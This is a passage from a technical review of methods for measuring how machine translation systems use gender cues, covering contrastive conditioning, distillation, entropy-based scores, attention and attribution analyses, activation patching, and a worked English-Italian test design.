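Distilled models don't put *Ding* in place of a noun in about one in 20 sentences, although the second column seems to suggest that they do. The human translations in the test were very different from what these models would write. On average, a distilled model's own translation scored 2.5 to 2.8 points higher than the version it preferred in the test, about twice the difference for the large models. With machine-written pairs, the difference fell to between 0.7 and 1.1 points. The distilled models had learned only from machine translations, so their rankings of less familiar text did not reliably predict their own output.

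Vamvas and Sennrich recommend building the pairs from machine-written text when the aim is to predict what a model will produce, and supporting any conclusion with evidence from a more natural setting. Human-written pairs are still useful for testing how a model handles unexpected wording. None of the four errors involved gender, but the advice is easy to apply to it. A researcher can start from the tested model's own translation and change only the words that show gender.

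Contrastive scoring and MPA use different pairs. In contrastive scoring, the source stays the same and the researcher supplies two translations. For MPA, Manna and colleagues change the source from "he" to "she" and the model writes both translations, which avoids the problem of unfamiliar text. Contrastive scoring also gives a model credit when its prior happens to match the pronoun, as ordinary accuracy does.

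### Using a second model as judge

Contrastive conditioning, which Vamvas and Sennrich (2021) introduced in *Contrastive Conditioning for Assessing Disambiguation in MT*, reverses the comparison. It keeps the translation fixed and changes the source. It has four steps:

1. The system under test translates a sentence such as "The assistant asked the doctor if she needs any help."
2. The researcher writes two clearer versions of the English, one with "the [female] doctor" and one with "the [male] doctor".
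3. A second translation model, the judge, scores the finished translation against each version.
4. The score for the correct source is divided by the sum of both scores. A result above 0.5 counts as the right gender.

For the German translation with *die Ärztin* (a woman doctor), the judge's scores were 0.794 with "[female]" and 0.745 with "[male]", which gives 0.794 / (0.794 + 0.745) = 0.516. For a translation with *den Arzt* (a man), the same ratio was 0.484, and for one that omitted the doctor, it was 0.501. All three ratios are close to 0.5 because the scores are averages over every word in the sentence, and most of the words have nothing to do with the doctor's gender.

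The method replaces the software that identifies the gender of a noun in WinoMT, and it can handle cases that such software can get wrong, such as German *Wache* ("guard"), which is grammatically feminine but can refer to a man. In German, the judge agreed with human annotators on 92.7% of the WinoMT translations they checked, compared with 86.3% for the software. In Russian, the judge did slightly worse than the software (72.7% against 75.5%), but the annotators agreed with each other little more than chance would predict, because Russian often uses masculine job titles for women. Giving less weight to results near 0.5 raised the judge's agreement with the annotators to 97.6% in German and 78.2% in Russian.

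Contrastive conditioning shows whether a translation has the right gender but not why, so testing whether a model uses a cue would require applying the method to both sentences of a minimal pair.

| Method | Source | Translation | Whose probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive scoring | one sentence | two prepared versions | the tested model's |
| MPA | "he" and "she" | the model's own, one for each source | none |
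| Cue weight from log-odds | "he", "she" and "they" | two prepared versions | the tested model's |
| Contrastive conditioning | "[male]" and "[female]" | one, by the tested model | the judge's |

### What the method found in distilled models

Vamvas and Sennrich developed the method to test whether distillation makes a model rely more on common forms. In their English-German training text, 77.8% of the translations of "doctor" were masculine and 2.0% were feminine, with the rest unclassified. When a large model retranslated the text, the figures were 83.5% and 1.4%. For a student model trained on those translations, they were 85.1% and 1.1%.

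These counts don't show whether the translations were wrong, because many of the English sentences may not have made the doctor's gender clear. The researchers therefore ran WinoMT on their models and recorded the lower of the masculine and feminine accuracies, which was consistently the feminine one. Among models with the same BLEU score (a measure of how closely a translation matches a human one), the distilled models' feminine accuracy was about 7.6 points lower in German and 5.2 points lower in Russian, a loss that BLEU alone would not reveal.

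In *Multi-Hypothesis Distillation of Multilingual Neural Translation Models for Low-Resource Languages*, Galiano-Jiménez, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce it by training each student on ten translations per sentence instead of one. They tested translation from English into Swahili, Igbo and Bambara on WinoMT, and used the 1.3-billion-parameter version of NLLB-200 to evaluate the translations.

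| Model | Swahili | Igbo | Bambara |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB-200, the teacher | 52.9% | 52.7% | 58.3% |
| Student, one translation per sentence | 49.2% | 49.4% | 50.8% |
| Student, ten translations from beam search | 51.0% | 50.2% | 50.3% |
| Student, ten translations from top-k sampling | 51.7% | 50.5% | 51.3% |

Top-k sampling picks each token at random from the *k* most likely ones. Galiano-Jiménez and colleagues conclude that training on several translations reduces gender bias, especially with sampling. But the gains are small, and the beam-search student did slightly worse in Bambara. On a test of this size, a system that guessed at random would score between about 48.4% and 51.6% in 95% of cases, and most of the students' scores are in that range.

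The choice of languages is a more serious problem. The paper illustrates the method with Spanish, where a woman CEO is *la Directora General* and a man is *el Director General*. Swahili, Igbo and Bambara have no masculine and feminine noun classes, and each uses the same pronoun for "he" and "she". A good translation usually won't indicate the CEO's gender, so the judge has nothing to detect and should score close to 50%. The results therefore provide little evidence about gender bias in either the students or the teacher. NLLB-200 also judged its own translations, which makes its higher scores harder to interpret.

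### When the judge shares the bias

A judge with a masculine default doesn't necessarily give masculine translations an unfair advantage, because it scores the same translation under both sources. Suppose its prior log-odds for the feminine form of "mechanic" are −3, and "[female]" adds 2 while "[male]" subtracts 2. The judge then gives the feminine form a probability of 27% with "[female]" and 0.7% with "[male]". For a woman mechanic, a feminine translation scores 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.007), or about 0.98, and a masculine one scores 0.73 / (0.73 + 0.993), or about 0.42, so the judge is right about both despite its strong prior.

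The prior affects the judge's confidence. The judge's score for the masculine error is much closer to 0.5 than its score for the correct feminine form, so a scheme that gives less weight to results near 0.5 could make a system look more accurate on women than it is. The judge's verdicts can also be wrong if the tag has too little effect or is applied to the wrong person. Saunders and colleagues found that a tag on one noun often changed the gender of the other noun, at least in systems trained on sentences about one person.

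Vamvas and Sennrich checked whether the choice of judge mattered by having several judges rank their 27 models. The rankings were almost identical for German WinoMT (average correlation 0.99) and similar for Russian (0.88). But the judges for each language were versions of the same system with different random starting points, so they probably shared many biases. The agreement with human annotators is better evidence that the judge was reliable.

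Bias is harder to avoid when a judge compares two translations of the same source. *Watching the Watchers* (Zaranis, Attanasio and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 automatic measures of translation quality on human translations that differed only in gender. When the English left the gender ambiguous, most scored the masculine version higher.

Most of the measures also made more errors for women when the English made the person's gender clear. When the cue was in the same sentence, xCOMET XL failed to score the correct translation higher in 10% of cases across eight languages, with 1.8 times as many errors for women as for men. When the cue was in the preceding sentence, the error rate rose to 29% and the ratio to 4.5. GPT-4o, prompted to rate the translations, had error rates of 16% with the cue in the same sentence and 44% with it in the preceding one. The exception was CometKiwi 23 XXL, which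 made slightly fewer errors for women than for men when the cue was in the same sentence, but 2.2 times as many when it came earlier. Developers also use such measures to select training data and choose between candidate translations, so a biased measure can pass its bias on to the systems it evaluates.

### Uncertainty as a measure of bias

Staliūnaitė and colleagues start from the idea that a model should be confident about gender when the source determines it and uncertain when it doesn't. Ordinary accuracy can test only the first requirement.

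To measure uncertainty, they sampled 128 translations of each sentence from each model and applied a measure called similarity-sensitive Shannon entropy, or S3E. It begins with the surprisal of a translation *y*, which is low if the model's other translations resemble it:

I(y) = −log(average similarity between y and the model's translations)

Similarity runs from 0 to 1, and a separate language model calculates it from numerical representations of the sentences. The entropy H is the average surprisal of the model's translations. It is near zero if they are all alike and rises as they become more varied.

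A simplified version counts two translations as identical if they give the noun the same gender and as completely different otherwise. In the Spanish example where OPUS-MT made a mechanic called "she" feminine in 43 of 128 translations, this gives

H = −(43/128) ln(43/128) − (85/128) ln(85/128) = 0.64

An even split between two genders would give the maximum entropy, 0.69. With "he" or "they", every translation was masculine, so the entropy was zero. The model was therefore less certain when "she" specified the gender than when "they" left it unspecified. S3E is also highest for "she", at 1.64, compared with 0.75 for "he" and 0.74 for "they". Its values are higher because it also reflects differences in the rest of the wording.

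The researchers built two scores from these quantities:

ΔI = (I(correct) − I(incorrect)) / average of the two

ΔH = (H(gender settled) − H(gender open)) / average of the two

ΔI and ΔH should both be negative. A negative ΔI means that the model's translations are closer to a human translation with the correct gender than to one with the wrong gender. For this comparison, professional translators translated 100 WinoMT sentences into Spanish, French, Ukrainian and Russian, with a masculine and a feminine version of each. A negative ΔH means that the model's translations vary more when the gender is open.

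The study covered M2M-100, Tower+, OPUS-MT and a version of OPUS-MT altered to reduce bias. The table shows the WinoMT results for two of them.

| Target language | Model | Gender accuracy | ΔI | ΔH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | OPUS-MT | 68.0% | −0.10 | +0.09 |
| Spanish | Tower+ | 86.9% | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| French | OPUS-MT | 64.3% | −0.04 | +0.20 |
| French | Tower+ | 75.8% | −0.27 | −0.74 |
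| Ukrainian | OPUS-MT | 45.3% | −0.03 | −0.10 |
| Ukrainian | Tower+ | 57.6% | −0.12 | −0.73 |
| Russian | OPUS-MT | 48.6% | 0.00 | −0.08 |
| Russian | Tower+ | 51.4% | −0.09 | −0.48 |

Across all 16 combinations of model and language, ΔI had a rank correlation of −0.84 with accuracy, which is negative because a lower ΔI is better. Much of this correlation comes from differences between languages and from Tower+, which was best on both measures in every language. The other three models had similar accuracy, and ΔI didn't reliably rank them by it. In Russian, for example, OPUS-MT was slightly more accurate than the other two but had the worst ΔI.

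On mGeNTE, a set of 1,500 sentences, half of them ambiguous, the correlation was −0.40 and not statistically significant. This test was less clear-cut because the "incorrect" translations were gender-neutral rather than wrong, and the sentences weren't designed around stereotypes.

A simple comparison of the log-probabilities of the two human translations did not correlate with accuracy on WinoMT (0.00). This doesn't rule out the log-odds method, which compares the same two versions under different pronouns. The human wording may also have been part of the problem, as it was for the distilled models. S3E partly avoids this problem because it measures how similar a human translation is to the model's own, rather than how likely the model is to produce it word for word.

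ΔH adds information that accuracy can't provide. In Spanish and French, all the models except Tower+ had a positive ΔH, so their translations varied more when the pronoun settled the gender than when it left the gender open. This would be expected if the models had a masculine prior that "she" counteracted and "they" did not. Tower+ had a negative ΔH in every language, including Russian, where it chose the right gender only about half the time. A model can therefore vary its translations appropriately when the gender is open and still often choose the wrong gender when it is settled.

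Entropy needs careful interpretation because it treats the two genders alike. The altered OPUS-MT made the mechanic called "she" feminine in 55 of 128 Spanish translations, up from 43. This improvement brought the split closer to even and raised S3E from 1.64 to 1.85. With "they" in Ukrainian, the original model always made the mechanic masculine and the altered one always made the mechanic feminine, so one fixed default replaced another. S3E can also rise for reasons unrelated to gender, for example if a model sometimes reads "they" as plural.

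### Systems that don't reveal their probabilities

Many commercial translation services return a single translation and no probabilities. Contrastive conditioning can still test them because it needs only their output. But its probabilities come from the judge, so it can't show whether a cue shifted the tested system's probabilities but not its choice of gender.

If a system gives different translations when asked repeatedly, researchers can estimate its probabilities by counting, but this works poorly for rare forms. In the invented example, *la meccanica* has a probability of 0.4% with "he", so it would appear about once in 250 translations. Measuring the weight of "he" would take thousands of translations. Even the 43 feminine translations out of 128 leave a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way.

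The sampling method can also hide a form completely. Staliūnaitė and colleagues excluded every token with a probability below 20%, so the feminine article could have had a probability of 19% with "they" and still never appeared in the 128 translations. In that case, the weight of "she" could be as low as about 0.7. Without the cutoff, zero feminine translations out of 128 would normally mean that the feminine had a probability below about 2.3%. Its log-odds would then be below −3.7 with "they", compared with −0.7 with "she", so "she" would have a weight of at least 3.

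## Looking for cue use inside the model

The weight of a cue shows how much "she" changes the probability of *la meccanica*, but not how the network produces that change. To find out, researchers examine the numbers the network computes between reading the English and writing the Italian.

Studies of a model's internals can support three claims of increasing strength. The weakest is that the network represents the cue's gender, so that its activations for "mechanic" differ recognisably when the mechanic is a woman. A stronger claim is that the translation of the noun draws on the pronoun. The strongest is that removing or replacing the cue's information inside the network changes the translation. Only this last claim is causal, because information can be present, and even reach the noun, without affecting the translation.

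Minimal pairs are also causal tests, but they change the sentence rather than the network. They can show that "she" affects the translation without showing which parts of the network carry its gender to the noun.

A model can represent a gender without always using it in the translation. *Different Speech Translation Models Encode and Translate Speaker Gender Differently* includes sentences where the model correctly encoded that the speaker was a woman, but the translation made some words describing her masculine and others feminine.

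### Does the noun's representation reflect the cue?

In *Is She Even Relevant?*, Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026) tested the weakest claim on BERT, a language model that learns by filling in hidden words. BERT doesn't translate, but its design resembles the encoder of a translation system. They trained their own version on Dutch books from a collection of 508 titles and about 26 million words, so that its associations could come only from that text.

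This model represents each word in a sentence as 768 numbers. Klein and colleagues collected the numbers for words that are masculine or feminine by definition, such as the Dutch for "king" and "queen", and trained a simple classifier to separate the two groups. The classifier was right more than 92% of the time on words it had not been trained on. Removing even the most informative number, which gave about 77% accuracy by itself, made almost no difference.

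The researchers then applied the classifier to occupation nouns in 5,148 short sentences, such as *De vrouw is een loodgieter* ("The woman is a plumber"). It agreed with the subject's gender in 82.5% of pro-stereotypical sentences and 43.7% of anti-stereotypical ones.

Rearranging the detailed results shows how little the subject mattered. The table gives the share of occupation nouns that the classifier labeled feminine. Some Dutch occupations have feminine forms, such as *verpleegster* beside *verpleger* ("nurse"), but the plain form can refer to anyone.

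| Occupation noun | Subject is a man | Subject is a woman |
|---|---|---|
| Male-dominated, plain form | 7% | 9% |
| Female-dominated, plain form | 60% | 60% |
| Male-dominated, feminine form | not tested | 83% |
| Female-dominated, feminine form | not tested | 97% |

For plain forms, replacing a man with a woman changed the result by no more than two percentage points. The classifier picked up the usual gender of the occupation or the noun's feminine ending, and hardly responded to the explicit cue.

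The cue may still have affected the noun. The table only counts the nouns on each side of the boundary, so it misses smaller shifts, just as MPA misses changes in probability that don't alter the output. The model may also store the gender of this particular plumber differently from the gender of "queen", in a form the classifier wouldn't detect. Klein and colleagues looked only at the final layer, and they acknowledge that their evidence is correlational and doesn't cover any practical task. Training on translation into Italian would also reward attaching gender to the noun more than training on filling in Dutch words does.

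### Attention from the noun to the pronoun

Attention gives a more direct view of whether a noun's translation draws on the pronoun. Each layer runs several attention calculations, called heads, in parallel, and each head has its own weights. In 2025, Manna and colleagues measured the attention weight from the English occupation noun to the pronoun in the encoders of OPUS-MT, NLLB-200 and mBART.

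The researchers focused on the encoder because the pronoun comes after the noun in these sentences. When the decoder produces *la bibliotecaria*, it hasn't yet translated "she", so attending to its own earlier output can't provide the gender cue. The decoder also attends to the encoder's output, but the researchers found no notable pattern in that attention.

The researchers looked for heads that gave the pronoun well over 0.08, the share each word would get from even attention in a sentence of average length:

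- In OPUS-MT, which has 48 encoder heads, a single head stood out, in the second of six layers.
- In NLLB-200 and mBART, which have 192 each, at least two heads stood out, in middle to deep layers for NLLB-200 and deeper ones for mBART.

Attention to masculine pronouns was weaker and more spread out than attention to feminine ones, especially in OPUS-MT and mBART. In NLLB-200, some attention heads responded more to feminine pronouns and others more to masculine ones. Manna and colleagues connect this with the masculine default, since a model that produces masculine forms anyway needs cues mainly for feminine ones.

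They also suggest that spreading the work over several heads may help, because NLLB-200 and mBART had higher MPA than OPUS-MT. This is a hypothesis at most, since the comparison covers only three models, which also differ in size and training. The 0.08 baseline is also easy to exceed. Heads rarely spread their attention evenly, and some of the 192 may attend more to the pronoun because of its position or other factors unrelated to gender.

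For the decoder-only models in their study, Manna and colleagues (2026) measured attention from the generated Italian noun and its article to the English pronoun. Each model has 1,024 attention heads. Attention to feminine pronouns was strongest in layers 8 to 20, and the researchers singled out two heads in layer 15.

| Model | Head 10, described person | Head 10, second person | Head 25, described person | Head 25, second person |
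|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| TowerBase | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| TowerInstruct | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.03 |

When the models translated the noun for the second person, attention to the pronoun stayed at or below 0.04. These heads therefore attend to it mainly when the model is translating the person the pronoun refers to. This is some evidence that the models don't take the shortcut of giving both people the pronoun's gender. It isn't conclusive, because gender could reach the second noun by another route, and the study didn't score that noun's gender.

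The researchers also checked whether TowerInstruct's chat format distorted the comparison. Total attention to the prompt was almost the same in each model, so the format probably doesn't explain the differences.

### More attention but no more correct pairs

Head 10's attention to the pronoun rose by more than half from Llama 2 to TowerBase, but MPA fell from 13.1% to 12.3%. MPA then tripled from TowerBase to TowerInstruct, although the same head's attention rose by only 0.02.

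Manna and colleagues suggest that further pretraining on translation data taught the model to find the cue and include it in the noun's representation, and that instruction tuning then taught it to act on that information. They cite earlier research which found that late training tends to strengthen what a model has already learned rather than add something new.

Part of this explanation doesn't work. The researchers say TowerInstruct uses the attention signals to reduce its Prior Bias, but they measured Prior Bias on sentences with "they". Attention to "she" can't affect a sentence that doesn't contain the word, so something else must have weakened the default.

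TowerInstruct could have a higher MPA because its default is weaker, without any new ability to use the cue. TowerBase may already have responded to "she" more strongly than Llama 2 did, but not strongly enough to overcome the default. But a much stronger response should have changed at least some nouns to the feminine, and TowerBase's accuracy on feminine sentences was slightly lower than Llama 2's (22.6% against 23.3%).

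Another possibility is that the extra attention carried something other than gender. What a head passes on is a weighted sum,

output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

where each a is an attention weight and each v is the information the head takes from that token. The study measured the weight on "she" but not the information. A head could give "she" a weight of 0.17 and pass on mostly that it is singular, or that it is the subject of its clause. Both are useful for translation, and neither determines the noun's gender.

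The choice of sentences makes it harder to decide between these explanations. The researchers averaged attention only over pairs that a model got right in both versions, and used 195 pairs from each model, about as many as TowerBase got right. The figures therefore leave out the roughly 88% of pairs that TowerBase got wrong. Much lower attention to "she" in those pairs would strengthen the case that attention matters, while equally high attention would mean that it doesn't distinguish the pairs TowerBase got right from those it got wrong.

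In the successful pairs, the cue's gender is also correlated with whether it matches the stereotype. In TowerBase, 77.4% of these pairs involve female-dominated occupations such as "librarian", so "she" usually matches the stereotype and "he" usually goes against it. Stronger attention to "she" could therefore be a response to its gender or to the match, a problem Manna and colleagues raised in their 2025 paper. It also affects the comparison between models, because only about half of TowerInstruct's successful pairs involve female-dominated occupations. Averaging attention to "she" separately for female-dominated occupations and male-dominated ones such as "mechanic" would help, though OPUS-MT has only about 17 successful pairs with male-dominated occupations.

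### What happens when researchers change the attention

Even a clear difference in attention would not show that the attention affected the output. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* describes a way to test for such an effect. The researchers force a head to give a chosen word a particular share of its attention, such as 1% or 99%, and scale its attention to the other words so that the total stays at 100%. They then measure how well the model ranks correct translations above incorrect ones.

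In EuroLLM 1.7B, a small translation-oriented language model, one attention head consistently linked the translated pronoun to the English one. Reducing that attention to 1% did not significantly change accuracy. The researchers suspect this is because other heads make the same link. Forcing a different head to attend to a relevant word in the earlier translation raised accuracy by 3.0 percentage points, from 83.1%. *Analyzing the Attention Heads for Pronoun Disambiguation in Context-aware Machine Translation Models* (2024) had earlier found similar heads that attended to the right words without affecting the result, and others that would have helped if they had attended to them more.

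In these experiments, the models had to choose a pronoun that agrees with an earlier noun, such as the German for "it", rather than choose between masculine and feminine occupation nouns. But the method would apply directly to head 10 in TowerBase. If cutting that head's attention to "she" left the translations unchanged, the rise from 0.11 to 0.17 would have little bearing on how the model chooses gender.

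### Scoring the influence of each source word

Attribution methods estimate how much each source word contributed to a particular word in the translation. These scores are based on the calculation through to the output, whereas attention weights describe one step inside the network.

Attanasio and colleagues used a method called integrated gradients in their 2023 study of Flan-T5 and mT0. It starts from a blank input and turns it gradually into the real sentence. Along the way, it measures how sensitive the model's preference for the chosen word is to each number representing the source. For one such number x, with the blank value x₀,

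attribution = (x − x₀) × average sensitivity along the path

The researchers combined these results into one score for each pair of source and target words, such as "she" and *mecánico*. The last step takes the overall size of the contributions and discards their signs. A high score therefore shows that the pronoun mattered, but not whether it favoured the masculine or the feminine.

The table shows the average influence of the pronoun on the translated occupation noun. The researchers could calculate it only where they found one of the expected forms of the noun, which was between 39% and 70% of sentences, depending on the model and language.

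| Pronoun and usual gender of the occupation | Flan-T5, Spanish | mT0, Spanish | Flan-T5, German | mT0, German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "he", male occupation | 0.162 | 0.189 | 0.149 | 0.165 |
| "he", female occupation | 0.150 | 0.177 | 0.221 | 0.210 |
| "she", female occupation | 0.161 | 0.203 | 0.266 | 0.244 |
| "she", male occupation | 0.174 | 0.201 | 0.254 | 0.199 |

"She" had more influence than "he" in six of the eight comparisons between sentences of the same kind. In Spanish, mT0 got the gender right for only about 12% of women in male-dominated occupations and for nearly all men in the same occupations, yet the pronoun had more influence in the sentences about women. This is consistent with the model using the pronoun but the prior outweighing it.

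Attanasio and colleagues conclude instead that the models "systematically overlook" the pronoun when they give a woman a masculine noun. They report that the pronoun's influence was about 14% lower in these translations than in correct ones, with no such consistent difference for men. But a 14% drop leaves most of the pronoun's influence in place, so "overlook" is too strong.

The direction of the difference is also uncertain. According to the caption of the published table, positive values mean a higher score in correct translations, so −14% would mean that the pronoun had more influence in the wrong ones. The caption is probably mistaken, because the paper's text and overall argument consistently support the opposite reading.

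The researchers used the scores to choose examples for the prompt. From the WinoMT sentences in which the pronoun had the least influence, they selected four that covered both genders and both kinds of stereotype. They translated these four by hand and put them before each new sentence. For comparison, they did the same with four randomly chosen sentences.

| Prompt for Flan-T5 | Spanish accuracy | Spanish stereotype gap | German accuracy | German stereotype gap |
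|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 65.1% | 35.1 | 67.5% | −1.2 |
| Four random examples | 68.9% | 22.2 | 67.4% | 24.4 |
| Four examples with low pronoun influence | 72.2% | 19.6 | 69.8% | −10.4 |

In Spanish, randomly chosen examples account for more than half of the 7.1-point gain. The rest may overstate the benefit of choosing examples by influence. Each example mentions a second person whose gender the English leaves open, and the researchers tried making that person's gender feminine, masculine or random. They report the best of these three versions for the examples chosen by influence, but only the random-gender version for the randomly chosen ones.

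The gains were also uneven. Some occupations, including "appraiser" and "therapist", improved, while others, including "farmer" and "veterinarian", got worse. At least one correction may have come from vocabulary in the examples rather than better use of the pronoun. Flan-T5 changed its translation of "clerk", a word that appeared in the examples, from *el secretario* to *la empleada*.

This was an early use of attribution to reduce gender errors in instruction-tuned models, and both models are now far behind current ones. *Mind the Inclusivity Gap* (2025) extends the approach to gender-neutral translation and examines the influence of different parts of the prompt.

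Attribution only estimates how much each part of the input influences the translation. A stronger check is to remove the highest-scoring part and see whether the translation changes, as Conti and colleagues did by hiding segments of speech recordings.

### Swapping "he" for "she" inside the network

Activation patching tests causes inside the network itself. It works by copying some of the network's numbers from one run into another:

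1. Run the model on the sentence with "she" and save its internal numbers.
2. Run it on the same sentence with "he" and record the log-odds of the feminine form.
3. Run the "he" sentence again, but replace the output of one component, such as an attention head, with the saved output from "she".
4. See how far the log-odds move towards their value for "she".

The share of the pronoun's effect that the component carries is

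(patched − "he") / ("she" − "he")

where each term is a log-odds value. The next table applies this to the invented mechanic from the previous section, whose log-odds were −5.0 with "he" and −1.0 with "she".

| Run | Log-odds of the feminine | Share of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| "he", unchanged | −5.0 | 0% |
| "he", with one head's output from "she" | −4.0 | 25% |
| "he", with the pronoun's own numbers from "she" at the input | −1.0 | 100% |
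| "she", unchanged | −1.0 | 100% |

All four log-odds are negative, so the model prefers *il meccanico* in every run. Patching can therefore trace a cue even when the prior outweighs it, including in pairs that fail on MPA. Researchers can also copy numbers from the "he" sentence into the "she" sentence to see which components a correct feminine translation depends on.

Repeating the test at different words and layers shows where the information travels. In an encoder, the gender of "she" can move to "mechanic" even though the pronoun comes later. In a decoder-only model, the English noun can't receive information from a later pronoun, so its activations are the same in both runs and patching them does nothing. The information has to reach the Italian article by another route, such as head 10 in layer 15. Measuring the log-odds for the second person's noun would show whether the same component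 also wrongly changes that noun's gender.

A negative result needs care. If several heads carry the same information, replacing one may have little effect, so researchers also need to patch groups of heads. Testing every component separately is slow too. Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, use a faster approximation called attribution patching:

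estimated effect = sensitivity of the output to the component × change in the component

Attribution patching estimates the effect of every component from two ordinary runs and one backward pass, which calculates all the sensitivities together. Brinkmann and colleagues use a slower, more accurate variant.

### Evidence from neighbouring experiments

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have applied activation patching to a "he"/"she" pair in text translation. Manna and colleagues recommended the method in 2025, and in 2026 they described their attention results as correlational. They know of only one earlier attempt to control gender inside a translation network, made in 2018 on an older type of network. The researchers in that study switched off individual units associated with gender, but they had difficulty controlling the output because the information was spread so widely through the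 network.

The closest recent experiment on pronouns comes from Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*. They gave four language models pairs of sentence openings such as "James lied because" and "Mary lied because", which the models would normally continue with "he" and "she". They searched the numbers at one point in the network for a single direction that controlled the choice of pronoun, and swapped only that direction instead of replacing all the numbers.

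The swap changed the models' preferred pronoun, and a direction found in one language often worked in others, including Italian. The swap worked at the name in early layers and at the words closer to the pronoun in later layers, which is consistent with the network passing gender information along the sentence. But the cue was a first name, the task was easy for the models, and no occupation suggested the opposite gender.

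Brinkmann and colleagues broke down the internal numbers of two language models, Llama 3 and Aya 23, each with about 8 billion parameters, into simpler components called features. One feature was among the most influential for grammatical gender in all 15 gendered languages they tested. They could change grammatical properties of translations by setting features to unusually high or low values. This shows that such features can control the output, but not that a cue like "she" normally affects the translation through them.

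Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2025), in *Dual Debiasing*, tried to remove stereotypes from a model while keeping real information about gender. Their way of measuring the result in English resembles the simple model of priors and cues:

preference for "he" = s × stereotype + f × factual gender + default

"Factual gender" here means the gender in words like "king" and "queen", and s and f measure how strongly the model responds to stereotypical and factual gender. In Llama 3 8B, the edit reduced s by 47%, from 0.262 to 0.140, but also reduced f by 37%, from 0.333 to 0.209. An earlier version of the method reduced both by nearly three quarters. The two are therefore hard to separate, and an edit meant to weaken a stereotype may also weaken the response to a genuine cue. The researchers also applied the method to translation, using prompts that ask for the German or Czech of sentences like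 "The X is there", which contain no pronoun to indicate gender.

Other studies show that the missing experiment is feasible. In *Translation Heads*, Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026) found one small group of attention heads for producing the target language and another for preserving the sentence's meaning. Disabling either group disrupted the corresponding task. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models* (2026) applies activation patching to gender in search systems, using documents that differ only in whether they mention women or men.

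Patching the same "he"/"she" pairs in Llama 2, TowerBase and TowerInstruct would help explain why TowerBase's extra attention brought no gain. If head 10 shifted the log-odds more in TowerBase than in Llama 2, the extra attention would be carrying gender information, but the default would still outweigh it. If the shift were no larger, the head would probably be carrying something else.

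## Building and scoring a test that isolates the cue

Minimal pairs and activation patching need sentences that differ only in the gender cue. WinoMT supplies such pairs, but the pronoun comes after the occupation noun, some sentences require world knowledge, and the standard score ignores the second person mentioned in each sentence. A purpose-built test can avoid these problems. The example below covers "mechanic" and "nurse" in translation from English into Italian.

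### A worked test for "mechanic" and "nurse"

The test uses three sentence patterns, each with a version that contains no cue.

| Pattern | With a feminine cue | Without a cue |
|---|---|---|
| Cue after the noun | The mechanic called the neighbour after hurting herself. | The mechanic called the neighbour after getting hurt. |
| Cue before the noun | After hurting herself, the mechanic called the neighbour. | After getting hurt, the mechanic called the neighbour. |
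| Neighbour first | The neighbour saw the mechanic hurt herself. | The neighbour saw the mechanic get hurt. |

Each pattern also has a version with "himself", and all the sentences appear again with "nurse" instead of "mechanic". That makes 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 sentences. Under English grammar, "herself" must refer to the mechanic in every case, while the neighbour's gender is unspecified.

A good translation of the first sentence is *La meccanica ha chiamato il vicino dopo essersi fatta male*. With "himself", *la meccanica* should become *il meccanico* and *fatta* should become *fatto*. The neighbour can be a man (*il vicino*) or a woman (*la vicina*), but the neighbour's gender should be the same in both versions.

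| Choice in the test | Rival explanation it rules out |
|---|---|
| "Himself" and "herself" in otherwise identical sentences | The system gives each noun a fixed gender, which is sometimes right by luck |
| A version without a cue | The system would have chosen the right form anyway |
| "Mechanic" and "nurse", each with both cues | A masculine default alone, or stereotypes alone, explain the errors |
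| Cue before and after the noun | The system copies the gender of an Italian word it has already written |
| A neighbour of unstated gender | The system gives everyone the cue's gender |
| The neighbour first in one pattern | The system gives the cue's gender to whoever comes first |
| Reflexive pronouns | The English was ambiguous or needed knowledge of the world |

The version without a cue serves the same purpose as Prior Bias but avoids the complications of "they". If the system translates that version with *il meccanico*, a masculine translation of the version with "himself" is only weak evidence that it used the cue, so the version with "herself" is the one that tests cue use.

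The position of the cue matters because Italian marks gender on the participle as well as the noun. When the cue comes first, the system may write the feminine participle *fatta* before it translates "mechanic", and can then make *la meccanica* agree with that participle. When the cue comes last, the system has to get the gender from the English. A system that succeeds only when the cue comes first is probably relying on the Italian it has already written.

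A pair passes if the translation makes the mechanic masculine with "himself" and feminine with "herself", and the neighbour's gender does not change. A system that chose every gender by coin flip would pass 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 12.5% of the time, compared with 25% for ordinary MPA. A system that gave everyone the cue's gender would score 100% on MPA but zero on this test.

Eighteen sentences are enough to illustrate the method but too few to evaluate a system. A full version would need many more occupations and several actions, since "hurt" may itself suggest one gender. It should also include male-dominated jobs whose feminine form is less awkward than *meccanica*, such as "farmer", since *contadino* and *contadina* are both ordinary words.

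### How software reads the gender

People could score a small test by hand, but larger ones rely on software. In 2019, Stanovsky and colleagues set out a procedure that later studies still use:

1. Translate every sentence.
2. Match the English occupation noun to its Italian counterpart. A program called fast_align learns which words correspond by comparing all the sentences with their translations.
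3. Read the gender of the matched word and its article, using a grammar-analysis program (spaCy, for Italian) and a few simple rules.
4. Compare the result with the gender of the English cue.

Step 2 can mistakenly match "mechanic" to *vicino*, and the software then reports the neighbour's gender as the mechanic's. This is more likely with a very small test, because fast_align has few examples to learn from. Adding other translated sentences would help.

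Step 3 has trouble with several kinds of Italian noun:

- **Nouns that begin with a vowel.** The article *l'* is the same for both genders. *L'infermiera* ("the nurse") still has a feminine ending, but *l'assistente* ("the assistant") gives no sign of gender. Writing "an assistant" in the English solves this, because Italian spelling distinguishes *un'assistente* (a woman) from *un assistente* (a man).
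- **Nouns with one form for both genders.** *Giornalista* ("journalist") can refer to a man or a woman, so the software has to read the article, *il* or *la*.
- **Nouns with a fixed grammatical gender.** *La guardia* ("the guard") is feminine even when the guard is a man, so the software can mark a correct translation as wrong.
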